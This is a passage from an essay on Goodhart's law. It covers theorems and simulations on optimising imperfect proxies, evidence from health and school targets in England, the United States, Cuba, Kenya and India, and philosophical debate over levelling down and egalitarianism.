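Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems about harm describe where the world ends up if the optimiser never stops. Neth points out that the theorems don't show how quickly it gets there, and that one would need to assume much more about the route to find out. In the table for health, stopping at any point before freedom fell to 2 would have left true value above its starting level.

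Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that any sufficiently small improvement in the proxy improves true value if two conditions hold. The first concerns the *sensitivity* of a feature, which is the extra true value that people get from spending a little more of the budget on it. The proxy must consist of the features with the highest sensitivity at present, and changes in those features must count the same in the proxy as in true value. Second, the optimiser must be efficient, meaning that it cuts other features only to free up budget for those in the proxy.

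A world at (2, 4) uses the full budget and is worth 6. Health is scarce, and a small increase in it uses a quarter as much of the budget as the same increase in freedom. Shifting resources into health raises true value to 6.64, where the two features are equal. If the optimiser continues, true value falls back to 6 at (4, 2) and to 4.25 at the end. A measure of health alone can therefore be an excellent guide for a population that is free but sickly, but it becomes a bad one as optimising it makes health less scarce. This is why Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell favour changing the proxy as the world changes.

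Even small steps can reduce true value. An inefficient optimiser might destroy a great deal of freedom for a trivial gain in health, and true value would then fall from the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if we can't rule this out, the only policy that guarantees no loss is to switch the optimiser off at once. Actual Balance is also compatible with an immediate decline.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used simulations to examine how often optimising a proxy first improves the true reward and then reduces it. They built many small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses square by square. For each world, they generated a random true reward and a series of proxies that resembled it to varying degrees, then increased the optimisation pressure on each proxy. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments,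 and they conclude that the pattern is common but not universal. The figure comes from random rewards in toy worlds, so it can't be used as an estimate for health targets or happiness surveys, but it is evidence against the idea that every imperfect proxy eventually becomes harmful.

Theory also supports stopping short. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that even where an extremely capable optimiser would cause a catastrophe, limiting its capability by the right amount yields valuable outcomes. Finding that amount is harder, because the measure may not show when to stop. In the health and freedom example, true value peaks when the spare budget runs out, but the health score keeps rising past that point with no sign that true value has begun to fall.

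## What happened when health and school results became targets?

Since the 1990s, governments have tied money, jobs and public embarrassment to measures of health and learning, and researchers have checked whether patients and pupils did better as the figures improved. Their evidence is harder to interpret than evidence from a simulation, because governments often change the rules for a whole country at once, leaving no comparison group. But it comes from real clinics and classrooms, under the moderate pressure that most policies apply.

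### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001, the Department of Health published an annual star rating for each organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS), based on its results on about 50 targets. Managers whose organisations did badly were more likely to lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror".

Reported performance improved fast. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. By spring 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were coming. From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000, but once the target counted towards star ratings, even the slowest service reached nearly 70 per cent. In March 2003 almost nobody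 in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 per cent of people on waiting lists, respectively, had waited that long.

Some of this improvement existed only on paper. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, leaving a suspicious spike in recorded times at eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds to meet a separate target of finding a bed within 12 hours for anyone who needed emergency admission.

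These were adversarial failures, and they could harm people the figures did not cover. An ambulance queueing outside a hospital cannot answer another call, and Bevan and Hood cite a newspaper report of a teenage boy whose death followed a two-hour ambulance delay. The British Medical Association also found that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring A&E waits. Patients in A&E during that period did get faster care, but the people whose operations were cancelled were worse off.

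The worst harm that Bevan and Hood document occurred at a major hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number was probably higher. The case involved no false records, yet the hospital's waiting-time figures would not have shown the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes the same mechanism. Follow-up appointments took doctors' time without adding to the score, so cutting them freed time for appointments that did.

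Nobody systematically audited the data, much of which came from the organisations being rated, so Bevan and Hood conclude that they cannot tell how much of the improvement was genuine. Patient surveys offer a rough check. According to official figures, 96 per cent of A&E patients in 2004–05 waited no more than four hours. In a survey, only 77 per cent of patients remembered waiting no more than four hours, up from 69 per cent two years earlier. If patients' memories were about as reliable in both years, waits did get shorter, but the official figures exaggerated how good the service was.

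Comparisons with the rest of the United Kingdom support that reading. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service without the target regime. It subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England to remove the influence of anything that affected both countries. The results differed between published and unpublished data, but in both, the share of people with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010), by the same team, looked for harmful side effects. It found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health, though a national average can hide serious harm in a single eye clinic.

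The ambulance target allows a similar comparison, because all the countries of the United Kingdom had it. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that England was the only country to include the target in a public ranking and the only one to meet it. Bevan, who had helped to catalogue the gaming, went on to defend the target regime in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), arguing that care had really improved. James Gubb took the other side of that debate, arguing that the focus on targets had left underlying problems in patient care untouched.

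### Did the four-hour target save lives?

Shorter waits could do patients more harm than good if doctors achieved them by rushing. The four-hour rule took effect in every English A&E department in 2004, which left no hospitals without it for comparison. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) got round this in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* by using records of how long each patient stayed.

Without a target, the number of patients leaving should change smoothly with length of stay, but the records show a huge spike just before four hours. Gruber and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the patients whose stays the target should not have affected, those who left within three hours or after more than 400 minutes. The gap between that curve and the real figures in the middle showed how many patients the target had moved across the four-hour line. They then calculated how many deaths to expect among patients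 who left between three and four hours, given that some would otherwise have stayed longer, and compared this with the number who died.

The target cut the average stay by 21 minutes for patients in the affected range and by 59 minutes for those it moved across the threshold. Deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent, or about four for every thousand affected patients. After a year, the reduction had shrunk to about 3 per cent.

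Doctors also admitted more people to wards to get them out of A&E in time. The chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, but there was no significant increase in the treatment patients received there. Gruber and colleagues call these admissions "placeholders". The government paid hospitals for them, and total costs rose by about 5 per cent. If the benefit lasted only a year and there were no later costs, the policy cost about $43,000 for each year of life it saved, slightly above the range the British health service usually accepts and well below common American benchmarks.

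The extra admissions, rather than the shorter waits, may have saved lives. To separate the two, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. The target shortened waits most for people with the most dangerous conditions, and deaths fell most among them too, although their admissions rose no more than other people's. When wards were crowded, hospitals had less room for placeholder admissions, yet deaths fell by about the same amount. Faster care therefore seems to have reduced deaths. Research on more than five million English patients fits this explanation. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arriving.

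The estimate is reliable only if the patients whom staff hurried were no healthier than those they left waiting, because healthier patients would have died less often anyway. Gruber and colleagues tested this and found that the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. Their method also cannot detect harm to patients who left A&E within three hours, though in several checks they found no evidence that hospitals had slowed those patients' care to meet the target.

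On this evidence, the four-hour target benefited patients overall, although hospitals could have spent some of the money better. Long waits are dangerous in themselves, and one way to meet the target was to treat people sooner. Much of what staff did to meet it therefore helped patients, even though some staff also manipulated the records.

### American penalties for readmission

Medicare, the American public insurer for people aged 65 and over, uses a measure less closely tied to health. Under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which the government announced in 2010, Medicare pays less to hospitals whose patients return unusually often within 30 days of going home. Penalties began in October 2012, at first for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A return can be a sign that staff sent a patient home too early or arranged no care afterwards. But some patients need to go back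 to hospital, and a patient who dies at home without returning does not count as a readmission.

Readmissions fell, and researchers disagree about whether some patients died as a result. In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) studied 8.3 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. They divided the decade into four 30-month periods, two before the program's announcement and two after, and calculated how much the death rate in the 30 days after discharge changed from each period to the next.

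| Change in death rate (percentage points) | Before the programme | After the announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | +0.15 |

For heart failure and pneumonia, deaths rose faster than the earlier trend, mostly among patients who did not return to hospital. This is what one would expect if hospitals were turning sick people away. Changyu Shen, one of the researchers, said in IDSE's *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care* (2018) that if the programme was responsible, it may have caused an additional 10,000 deaths in five years. The team's discussion, reprinted on the same page, suggests this may have happened because hospitals stood to gain up to 10 to 15 times as much from reducing readmissions as from reducing deaths.

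Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, used largely the same Medicare records and found no evidence of harm. They calculated monthly death rates and tested whether the trend changed when the government announced the programme or when the penalties began. Readmissions for heart failure were flat before the announcement and then fell by 0.085 percentage points a month. The trend in deaths after discharge did not change significantly for any of the three conditions. For heart failure and pneumonia, these deaths had been rising since 2007 or earlier, well before the programme was announced.

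The disagreement over heart failure is partly about certainty. Khera and colleagues estimated that deaths after discharge rose by an extra 0.006 percentage points a month once the government had announced the programme. That would add 0.18 points over 30 months, but the margin of error included zero, so their result neither shows harm nor rules out harm of roughly the size that worried Wadhera and colleagues. For pneumonia, the two teams' estimates for the period after the announcement point in opposite directions.

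The results are less alarming when deaths are counted from the day of admission. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant association between the start of penalties and deaths within 45 days of admission for any of the three conditions, though they did find one between the announcement of penalties and heart failure deaths. Khera and colleagues found that, after adjusting for how ill patients were, combined deaths in hospital and in the 30 days after discharge fell for all three conditions. Some patients may therefore have died in the weeks after discharge rather than in hospital, without any increase in total deaths.

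A change in who goes into hospital could also mislead both teams. Suppose a hospital admits 100 people with heart failure, of whom 80 are mild cases with a 5 per cent risk of death and 20 are severe cases with a 20 per cent risk. We would expect eight deaths, a rate of 8 per cent. If doctors learn to treat 40 of the mild cases just as well at home, the hospital admits only 60 people and we would expect six deaths. Its death rate has risen to 10 per cent although nobody is worse off. Analysts at the commission that advises Congress on Medicare offered this kind of explanation for a study's finding that the share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.2 to 8.6 per cent, according to Cardiovascular Business' *New analysis*. Statistical adjustment for illness corrects this problem only as far as insurance records show how ill people are.

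Some evidence also counts against the suspicion that patients died because hospitals refused to readmit them. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* compared actual deaths with projections from earlier trends. Among white patients with heart failure, deaths were 0.67 percentage points above the projection. Among Black patients, whose readmissions had fallen further, deaths were not significantly above it. If refused readmissions were the main cause of the extra deaths, one would expect a larger increase among Black patients, but the difference between the two groups was too small to be conclusive.

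*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) estimates the effect of the penalties by using the fact that some hospitals had more to lose from them than others. Hospitals' responses to the penalties accounted for two thirds of the fall in readmissions and also reduced deaths from heart attacks. About half of the decrease in readmissions came from better care. The rest came from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. This is a causal failure, because it improves the score without making anyone healthier. Despite this gaming, the programme seems to have benefited heart attack patients overall. It may have harmed heart failure patients, but the evidence does not establish that it did.

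The programme also has a regressional problem. Each hospital has a limited number of patients, so luck strongly affects its readmission rate. The American Hospital Association (2020), which represents the hospitals that pay the penalties, publicised a study that found that 20.9 per cent of hospitals should have received a penalty for heart attack readmissions but did not. University of Michigan's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, U-M study finds* (2026) reported that, because the calculation uses only patients in traditional Medicare, some hospitals that do a reasonable job of keeping patients from returning have received harsher penalties than they should. Such errors take money from the wrong hospitals, but they do not give doctors a reason to turn patients away.

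### Infant mortality in Cuba

Cuba reports a lower infant mortality rate (deaths in the first year of life) than many rich countries. *CCHD Screening Implementation Efforts in Latin American Countries* gives the rate as 4.0 per thousand live births, the lowest in Latin America. The government treats the figure as evidence that its social policies work. Berdine, Geloso and Powell (2018) report in *Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity* that doctors face penalties for missing targets, and argue that this has corrupted the figures.

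Their first charge concerns how doctors classify deaths. Infant mortality includes early neonatal deaths, which occur in the first week after birth, but not late fetal deaths, which occur in the womb late in pregnancy. A doctor who wants to meet the target can record an early neonatal death as a late fetal death. Many of the same conditions cause both, so the ratio between them should be fairly similar from country to country. Gonzalez (2015), in *Infant Mortality in Cuba*, found between 1.04 and 3.03 late fetal deaths for each early neonatal death in other countries, and about six in Cuba.

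If Cuban doctors recorded 700 deaths as 600 late fetal deaths and 100 early neonatal deaths, the correction would keep the total but change the split. If the true ratio of late fetal to early neonatal deaths were 3.03, the highest found elsewhere, about 174 of the 700 would be early neonatal deaths. If it were 1.04, the lowest, about 343 would be. Gonzalez applied the same reasoning to the official infant mortality rate of 5.79 per thousand and estimated that the true rate was between 7.45 and 11.16.

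Hospitals disagree over how to classify deaths even without a national target. *Variation in classification of live birth with newborn period death* examined 31 hospitals in one state between 1995 and 2000. The state's infant mortality rate was 8.95 per thousand, but it would have been 7.50 if every hospital had classified deaths like the hospitals most inclined to record fetal deaths, and 10.64 if every hospital had classified them like the least inclined. Cuba's ratio is further from the norm than ordinary disagreement would suggest, but prenatal screening could explain part of the gap. More than 99 per cent of pregnant women in Cuba have a scan of the baby's heart, and many pregnancies end in abortion after the scan finds a serious defect. Some of those babies would have died soon after birth, so screening would reduce early neonatal deaths and raise the ratio even if every doctor kept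 honest records.

The second charge is that doctors press women with risky pregnancies to have abortions. Berdine and colleagues argue that doctors do this to keep infant mortality down. They estimate that if just 5 per cent of Cuba's abortions happened under such pressure, correcting for both practices would lower the figure for men's life expectancy by about one and a half to two years. The 5 per cent is illustrative, as nobody has reliable figures for how often doctors apply this pressure. Many women also want to have a scan and then decide freely whether to continue the pregnancy.

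*The virtues of repression*, which disputes these arguments, accepts that the Cuban government has consistently violated civil and political rights, but maintains that the country's health indicators are excellent by global standards even after the figures are corrected. The corrected infant mortality rates support this, since even 11.16 per thousand is low for a poor country. *Mortality Decline in Cuba, 1900-1959* says that the revolutionary government redistributed income and expanded health care, family planning, education, sanitation and water supply among the poor, and that these changes played a decisive part in giving Cuba the lowest infant mortality in Latin America by 1995.

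The policy, then, probably did benefit infants, though by less than the official figures suggest. But it seriously harmed women whose doctors pressed them into abortions, and those abortions improved the infant mortality rate. False classification only moves deaths between categories, so an outsider could correct for it by adding late fetal and early neonatal deaths together. Death statistics can't reveal pressure on pregnant women, however they are combined. Someone would have to ask the women, and they would have to be able to answer safely.

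### Test scores in American schools

In 1996 Chicago began putting low-scoring schools on probation and holding back pupils who did badly on tests. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, applied similar pressure nationwide. It required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics and to impose sanctions on schools where too few reached a "proficient" score.

Some Chicago teachers responded by changing their pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for two signs of this cheating. A class whose teacher had cheated should show a large jump in scores and then lose much of it the following year, when the pupils took the test with someone else. Its answer sheets should also contain strange patterns, such as a block of identical correct answers to hard questions from children who had got easy ones wrong. They estimated that serious cheating occurred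 in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that its frequency responded strongly even to small changes in incentives.

Chicago later retested some classes under supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes suspected of cheating, while classes with large gains and normal answer sheets kept most of their gains. The retest limited the damage and cleared good teachers of suspicion. The NHS had no such check when nobody audited its waiting times. Cheating can also harm pupils, because a child whose real score would have led to extra summer teaching may miss it if a teacher corrected the answers.

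Pass marks also give schools a reason to focus on pupils who are close to passing. If three pupils would score 30, 58 and 85 on a test with a pass mark of 60, a school that wants more passes gains most from helping the pupil on 58, since the first is unlikely to pass and the third will pass anyway. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) looked for this effect in Chicago by comparing pupils who took a test after it began to count with similar pupils who had taken it before. Reading and mathematics scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils did not score higher, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed.

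This can happen without any pupil or teacher cheating. The proxy counts only passes, so a child who improves from 30 to 45 but still fails adds nothing to it. Neal and Schanzenbach found that the weakest pupils missed out on gains that others made. These pupils were made worse off only if teachers took time away from them, and the lack of a gain does not show that by itself.

Higher scores among the rest could have come from practising for the test instead of learning mathematics. Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, avoided this problem by using a national test that carries no rewards or penalties for schools, so teachers had little reason to drill for it. They compared states that already had their own accountability systems, where the new law changed less, with states that had none. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores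 by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also found mathematics gains among low-achieving eighth-graders, but no improvement in fourth-grade reading.

The national gain for weaker pupils is consistent with the findings from Chicago. Many low-achieving pupils across the country were presumably close enough to their state's pass mark for schools to think extra help worthwhile, whereas the weakest pupils in Chicago were far below it. The mathematics gain is still good evidence that a crude target can produce real learning, but it does not show what happened in history, art and other subjects that the law did not use to judge schools.

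### Paying teachers for results

Randomised trials give a cleaner comparison than changes in national law. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied a scheme in Kenya that offered teachers prizes for their pupils' exam results. The researchers chose 50 of 100 primary schools at random for the scheme. Teachers in those schools did not attend more often or set more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. Scores rose on the exams that determined the prizes, but the gains did not last after the scheme ended.

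Teachers put most of their extra effort into raising scores and little into lasting knowledge, which makes this a causal failure. The result was a shortfall, since pupils seem to have learned about as much as they would have without the scheme, and the prize money could have paid for something better. The scheme did penalise schools for pupils who missed the exam, so teachers could not improve their average by encouraging weak pupils to stay at home.

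A similar idea worked much better in India. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, tested bonuses for teachers in government-run primary schools in Andhra Pradesh. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They did better both on questions that tested understanding and on those that tested memory. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus.

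Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula may help explain the contrast between the Indian and Kenyan schemes. Under the formula, a bonus for one subject is most useful when teaching that subject makes other teaching easier. A child who learns to read can also read a science book, but practising one exam format helps with little else. The Indian tests included questions that were hard to prepare for by rote, so real teaching was a better way to earn the bonus, whereas exam practice remained an easier way to earn it under the Kenyan scheme.

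### How far the measures were from their maximum

People gamed every one of these policies, for example in ambulance logs and on answer sheets, but no study here establishes that a target made the whole population it covered worse off. English emergency patients and American fourth-graders gained on outcomes that the people under pressure to meet the targets had little chance to falsify. Whether readmission penalties killed patients is still disputed. The documented harms fell on particular groups, such as the eye patients whose follow-up appointments a hospital cancelled.

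But none of these schemes came close to maximising its measure. A hospital could have met the four-hour target every time by turning away anyone with a complicated illness. American hospitals could have eliminated readmissions by refusing to take any patient back, and a ministry could have brought infant mortality close to zero by preventing all but the safest pregnancies. Each of these policies would have produced better figures than the real schemes did, while doing people terrible harm.

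Services were under less pressure to improve once they had met a target. Ambulance services tried to reach 75 per cent and had little reason to exceed it. Soviet factory managers, whom Bevan and Hood discuss as a precedent, avoided beating their targets by much because planners would demand more the next year. The four-hour rule required hospitals to get 98 per cent of patients through in time at first, and 95 per cent from 2010. This allowed for patients who needed longer, although hospitals still tried to get as many through as possible.

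The other restraint was that the people doing the work had their own aims. Gruber and colleagues point out that doctors treat a knife wound immediately whatever the target, because they care whether the patient lives. Patients could also complain, journalists could investigate, and a hospital that turned everyone away would have faced the courts. Cuba had the weakest protection of this kind, and critics allege that officials there interfered in women's decisions about their own pregnancies to get better figures.

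## Is equality an improvement when nobody gains from it?

Some targets did good because hospitals could meet them by treating patients sooner, and schools by teaching pupils better. One way to meet a target for equality is to make the better off worse off. Suppose that in world A half the people have a welfare of 10 and half have 4, while in world B everyone has 4. These numbers include everything that affects how well a life goes for the person living it. If people at the bottom of world A feel humiliated, the 4 already includes that.

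Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 as one person comes to have everything. They normally apply it to income, but the formula works for welfare too:

Gini = (sum of the gaps between people, counting each pair twice) / (2 × number of people² × mean)

Two people can stand for the two halves of world A. Their welfare differs by 6, which the Gini formula counts twice to give 12, and their mean welfare is 7. The Gini is therefore 12 / (2 × 4 × 7), or about 0.21. In world B it is 0. A government that cared only about the Gini would count the move from A to B as a complete success, although half the population has lost 6 units of welfare and the other half has gained nothing. Making a distribution more equal by making the better off worse off, without benefiting anyone, is called *levelling down*.

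Lowering the Gini coefficient by making some people worse off and nobody better off is bad for people, but the resulting equality might still be good in itself. If it is, a Gini target at least measures one thing that matters. If equality matters only for its effects on people's lives, there is no reason to lower the Gini this way.

### The levelling down objection

In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) raises the levelling down objection against telic egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself. The objection applies to the two worlds as follows.

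1. According to telic egalitarianism, it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others.
2. If that is true, the disappearance of inequality is in one respect a change for the better, however it comes about.
3. The move from A to B removes the inequality, makes half the people worse off and makes nobody better off.
4. So telic egalitarianism implies that the move is in one respect a change for the better.
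5. But the move is not better in any respect.
6. So telic egalitarianism is false.

Most egalitarians care about welfare as well as equality, and would say that B is worse than A overall. Parfit points out that this does not answer the objection, because step 5 denies that the move is good in any way. A telic egalitarian must find something good in a natural disaster that ruins the better off and helps no one, and in blinding the sighted without giving sight to the blind.

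Redistribution that helps people is not levelling down. Parfit imagines a world where every birth produces twins, one sighted and one blind, and surgeons transplant one eye from the sighted twin to the blind one. The blind twin gains a great deal, and Parfit is inclined to think the policy justified.

Parfit also distinguishes two kinds of telic egalitarian. Strong egalitarians think that a rise in inequality can make an outcome worse overall even if some people gain and nobody loses. Moderates think that in such cases the gain in welfare always outweighs the loss of equality. They prefer a world with half the people at 100 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 100, but they may prefer everyone at 100 to a world with half at 70 and half at 200, even though the average there is 135. Only strong egalitarians could prefer B to A overall, so Parfit and the moderates disagree only about whether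 B is better in one respect.

Parfit thinks the objection has great force but is not decisive. He hesitates partly because of a case he calls the Divided World, in which two halves of humanity do not know of each other's existence. In one version, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 145. Many people judge the second better despite its lower average. Since the inequality in the first version cannot cause envy or oppression, this judgment may seem to show that inequality is bad in itself.

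### Temkin's defence of equality

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts step 4 but rejects step 5. He argues that step 5 gets most of its appeal from the person-affecting claim. The objection needs a strong version of this claim, on which one outcome cannot be better or worse than another *in any respect* unless it is better or worse for someone in some respect. Temkin gives two kinds of case against this strong version.

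The first is the non-identity problem, which Parfit had raised in earlier work. Suppose a generation can use up natural resources and have children now, which gives the parents a welfare level of 12 and the children 4. Or it can conserve resources and have children a few years later, which gives both parents and children 9. Children conceived later come from different eggs and sperm, so they are different people. Using up the resources therefore leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, because the parents gain and the children, whose lives are worth living, would not otherwise have existed. Yet most people think it is the worse choice.

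A defender of the person-affecting claim could limit it to choices that do not affect who exists. The limited claim would still support the levelling down objection, since A and B contain the same people. Temkin's second case therefore keeps the population fixed. In an afterlife, saints are at 8 and sinners at 4, in proportion to how they lived. The sinners are then raised to 12 while the saints stay at 8. Nobody is worse off, but Temkin thinks an outcome in which mass murderers fare better than saints is worse with respect to justice.

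John Broome, who defends a principle similar to the person-affecting claim, replied that the change is worse for the saints, because suffering an injustice is bad for you. Temkin answers that the saints might live in a separate heaven and never hear of the sinners, or might be pleased for them. It is hard to see how their lives would then be going worse. He also considers a case with no saints, where all the sinners live in bliss. This still seems unjust to Temkin, and there is nobody else for it to be bad for. Broome sees no injustice there, because he thinks justice requires only that sinners do worse than saints. Temkin objects that, on this view, a world where everyone is wretched would be just as good in terms of justice as one where only thugs are. Readers who doubt that anybody deserves to do badly will find the example weaker than Temkin does.

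Temkin also argues that none of the three main theories of welfare supports the person-affecting claim in the way the objection requires. A hedonist about welfare can consistently hold that justice matters too, even though justice is not a feeling. On a desire theory, levelling down could be good in one respect *for* somebody who deeply wants an equal society. An objective list of what is good for people might include equality itself. On the last two theories, the person-affecting claim can still be true, but it no longer shows that levelling down is good for nobody.

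Temkin also replies that equality is one value among several. He thinks a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some people are, but he does not think we should blind anyone. He adds that utility, justice or freedom would also have terrible implications if it were the only thing people pursued.

This is a good answer to anyone who rests the objection on the person-affecting claim, but Parfit does not. He finds that claim less plausible than the objection and thinks it cannot strengthen the objection. Someone could agree with Temkin about the saints and still see nothing good in blinding the sighted. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* develops a position of this kind. This position ties value to individuals in a way that rules out egalitarianism but allows many other ideals that do not depend on benefits to people.

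Egalitarians sometimes reply that any view with more than one value will call terrible things good in some respect. Arrhenius and Mosquera, in *Positive Egalitarianism Reconsidered*, give the example of a hedonist, who must say that adding a life of suffering is good in one respect if that life contains one minute of pleasure. Nobody thinks this refutes hedonism. But the minute of pleasure is good for the person who has it, whereas the equality in world B is good for no one, which was the original complaint.

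### Giving priority to the worse off

Parfit suggests that people troubled by the objection could adopt prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian looks at how badly off each person is and ignores how they compare with others. In Parfit's analogy, people at high altitudes find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

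Prioritarianism can explain a preference for the equal outcome in the Divided World without valuing equality. When 100 and 200 become 145 each, the worse off gain 45 and the better off lose 55, but the gain counts for more because it goes to people who have less. In the move from A to B, people lose and nobody gains, so a prioritarian has no reason to welcome it.

Persson (2010), in *Prioritarianism, Levelling Down and Welfare*, argues that prioritarians face the levelling down objection too, and that they also have worse problems. As Weber (2014) explains the first charge in *Prioritarianism*, levelling down removes the benefits that count for least, which raises the average moral value of the benefits that remain. Suppose the moral value of a life is the square root of its welfare. In world A, two people have 10 and 4 units of welfare, with a total moral value of √10 + √4, or about 5.16,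 which is 0.37 per unit. In world B, two people have 4 units each, with a total moral value of 4, which is 0.50 per unit.

Weber replies that prioritarians want the total to be high, and the total has fallen from 5.16 to 4. The average has risen, but prioritarians do not value the average. Porter (2011), in *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection*, also challenges the argument, which he takes to depend on the claim that anyone indifferent to the average must be indifferent to the overall value. This claim seems false, since a shopkeeper can want high total profits without caring about the profit per item.

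Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, reaches a conclusion similar to Persson's by a different argument. As Weber summarises it, Brown holds that one outcome is better than another in a given respect if a difference in that respect alone would make it better overall. When two worlds have the same total welfare, a prioritarian prefers the more equal one, so Brown counts equality as a respect in which B is better. Weber answers that prioritarians do not value equality for its own sake, so B is not better in their terms.

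Temkin draws a more modest conclusion from Persson's work, that prioritarians cannot consistently use a strict person-affecting view against egalitarians. Suppose we can raise someone in world A from 4 to 5 or someone else from 10 to 11. Prioritarians say that the first change improves the world more, although each change gives one person one unit. So they, like egalitarians, let the value of an outcome depend on something other than how much people gain. This seems right, but prioritarians can still hold that every improvement must benefit *somebody*, which rules out levelling down.

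Persson's more serious charge is that prioritarianism favours what he calls welfare diffusion, spreading a quantity of welfare over as many people as possible so that each gets very little. With the square-root rule, one person at 100 has a moral value of 10, while a hundred people at 1 have a total moral value of 100. Even 25 people at 1, with a quarter of the welfare, would score higher than the one person at 100. A government that used this rule to choose the size of its population would have reason to create as many barely tolerable lives as it could. The problem disappears if the rule applies only to a fixed group of people, which is how most policies use it.

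### Valuing equality only in some cases

Another way to avoid the objection is to say that inequality is bad in itself, but only when it disadvantages somebody. Andrew Mason proposed this view, known as conditional egalitarianism, in a 2001 paper cited in Huemer's *Against Equality and Priority* (2012). The inequality in world A does not disadvantage anyone compared with world B, so on Mason's view B is in no respect better than A. If the alternative were a world with everyone at 6, the poorer half of A would be better off there, so the inequality in A would count as bad.

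An example that Weber uses to examine the objection in general poses a problem for this proposal. It reaches world B in two steps.

| | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Halfway world | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| World B | 4 | 4 | 0 |

At the first step the gap shrinks and the second group gains. At the second step it shrinks again and the first group gains. Both steps therefore seem to improve equality in the way a conditional egalitarian values. If the halfway world is better than A in respect of equality, and B is better than the halfway world, then B should be better than A, even though moving from A to B is levelling down. The conditional egalitarian can reply that the badness of an inequality depends on which alternative we compare it with, so the two comparisons do not imply that B is better than A. This is consistent, but it means giving up a single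 ranking of worlds by equality, which a government with a single index of inequality needs.

*Deontic* egalitarians hold that we should sometimes aim for equality because justice requires it, but deny that inequality in itself makes an outcome worse. Parfit thinks they avoid the objection, since they don't have to see anything good about world B. But they also can't object to the inequality in the Divided World, because nobody there has done anything wrong.

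O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that deontic egalitarians do not escape the levelling-down objection. The objection can be restated as the claim that we never have reason to bring about equality in a way that makes everybody worse off. If justice gives us a duty to promote equality, that duty could sometimes give us such a reason. Suppose half the people in a world became richer than the rest through fraud, and what they took cannot be returned. A deontic egalitarian may have a reason of justice to take it away from them anyway, even if doing so leaves everyone somewhat worse off. One could add that justice only ever requires raising people up, but O'Neill considers this view peculiar and only weakly egalitarian.

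O'Neill himself thinks inequality is bad because it harms relations between people. It creates stigma, domination and servility, and it damages self-respect and fellowship. He compares a class-ridden society, with half the people at a welfare level of 100 and half at 150, with a classless society where everyone is at 99. He thinks the second is in one way better even though everyone is worse off, because living together as equals has a value beyond its effect on welfare. But he also describes a society where equality of welfare has no value, because everyone is at 75 and two equally poor groups take turns oppressing each other.

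On this view, the Gini is a proxy for decent social relations. O'Neill relies on what he calls a "deep social fact", that reducing inequality almost always improves those relations. This may well be true of the policies that democracies usually consider. But under Goodhart's law, such regularities tend to break down when the measure becomes a target. A regime that tried to minimise the Gini could reach a Gini of zero with O'Neill's two groups of oppressors.

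### Huemer's argument against equality and priority

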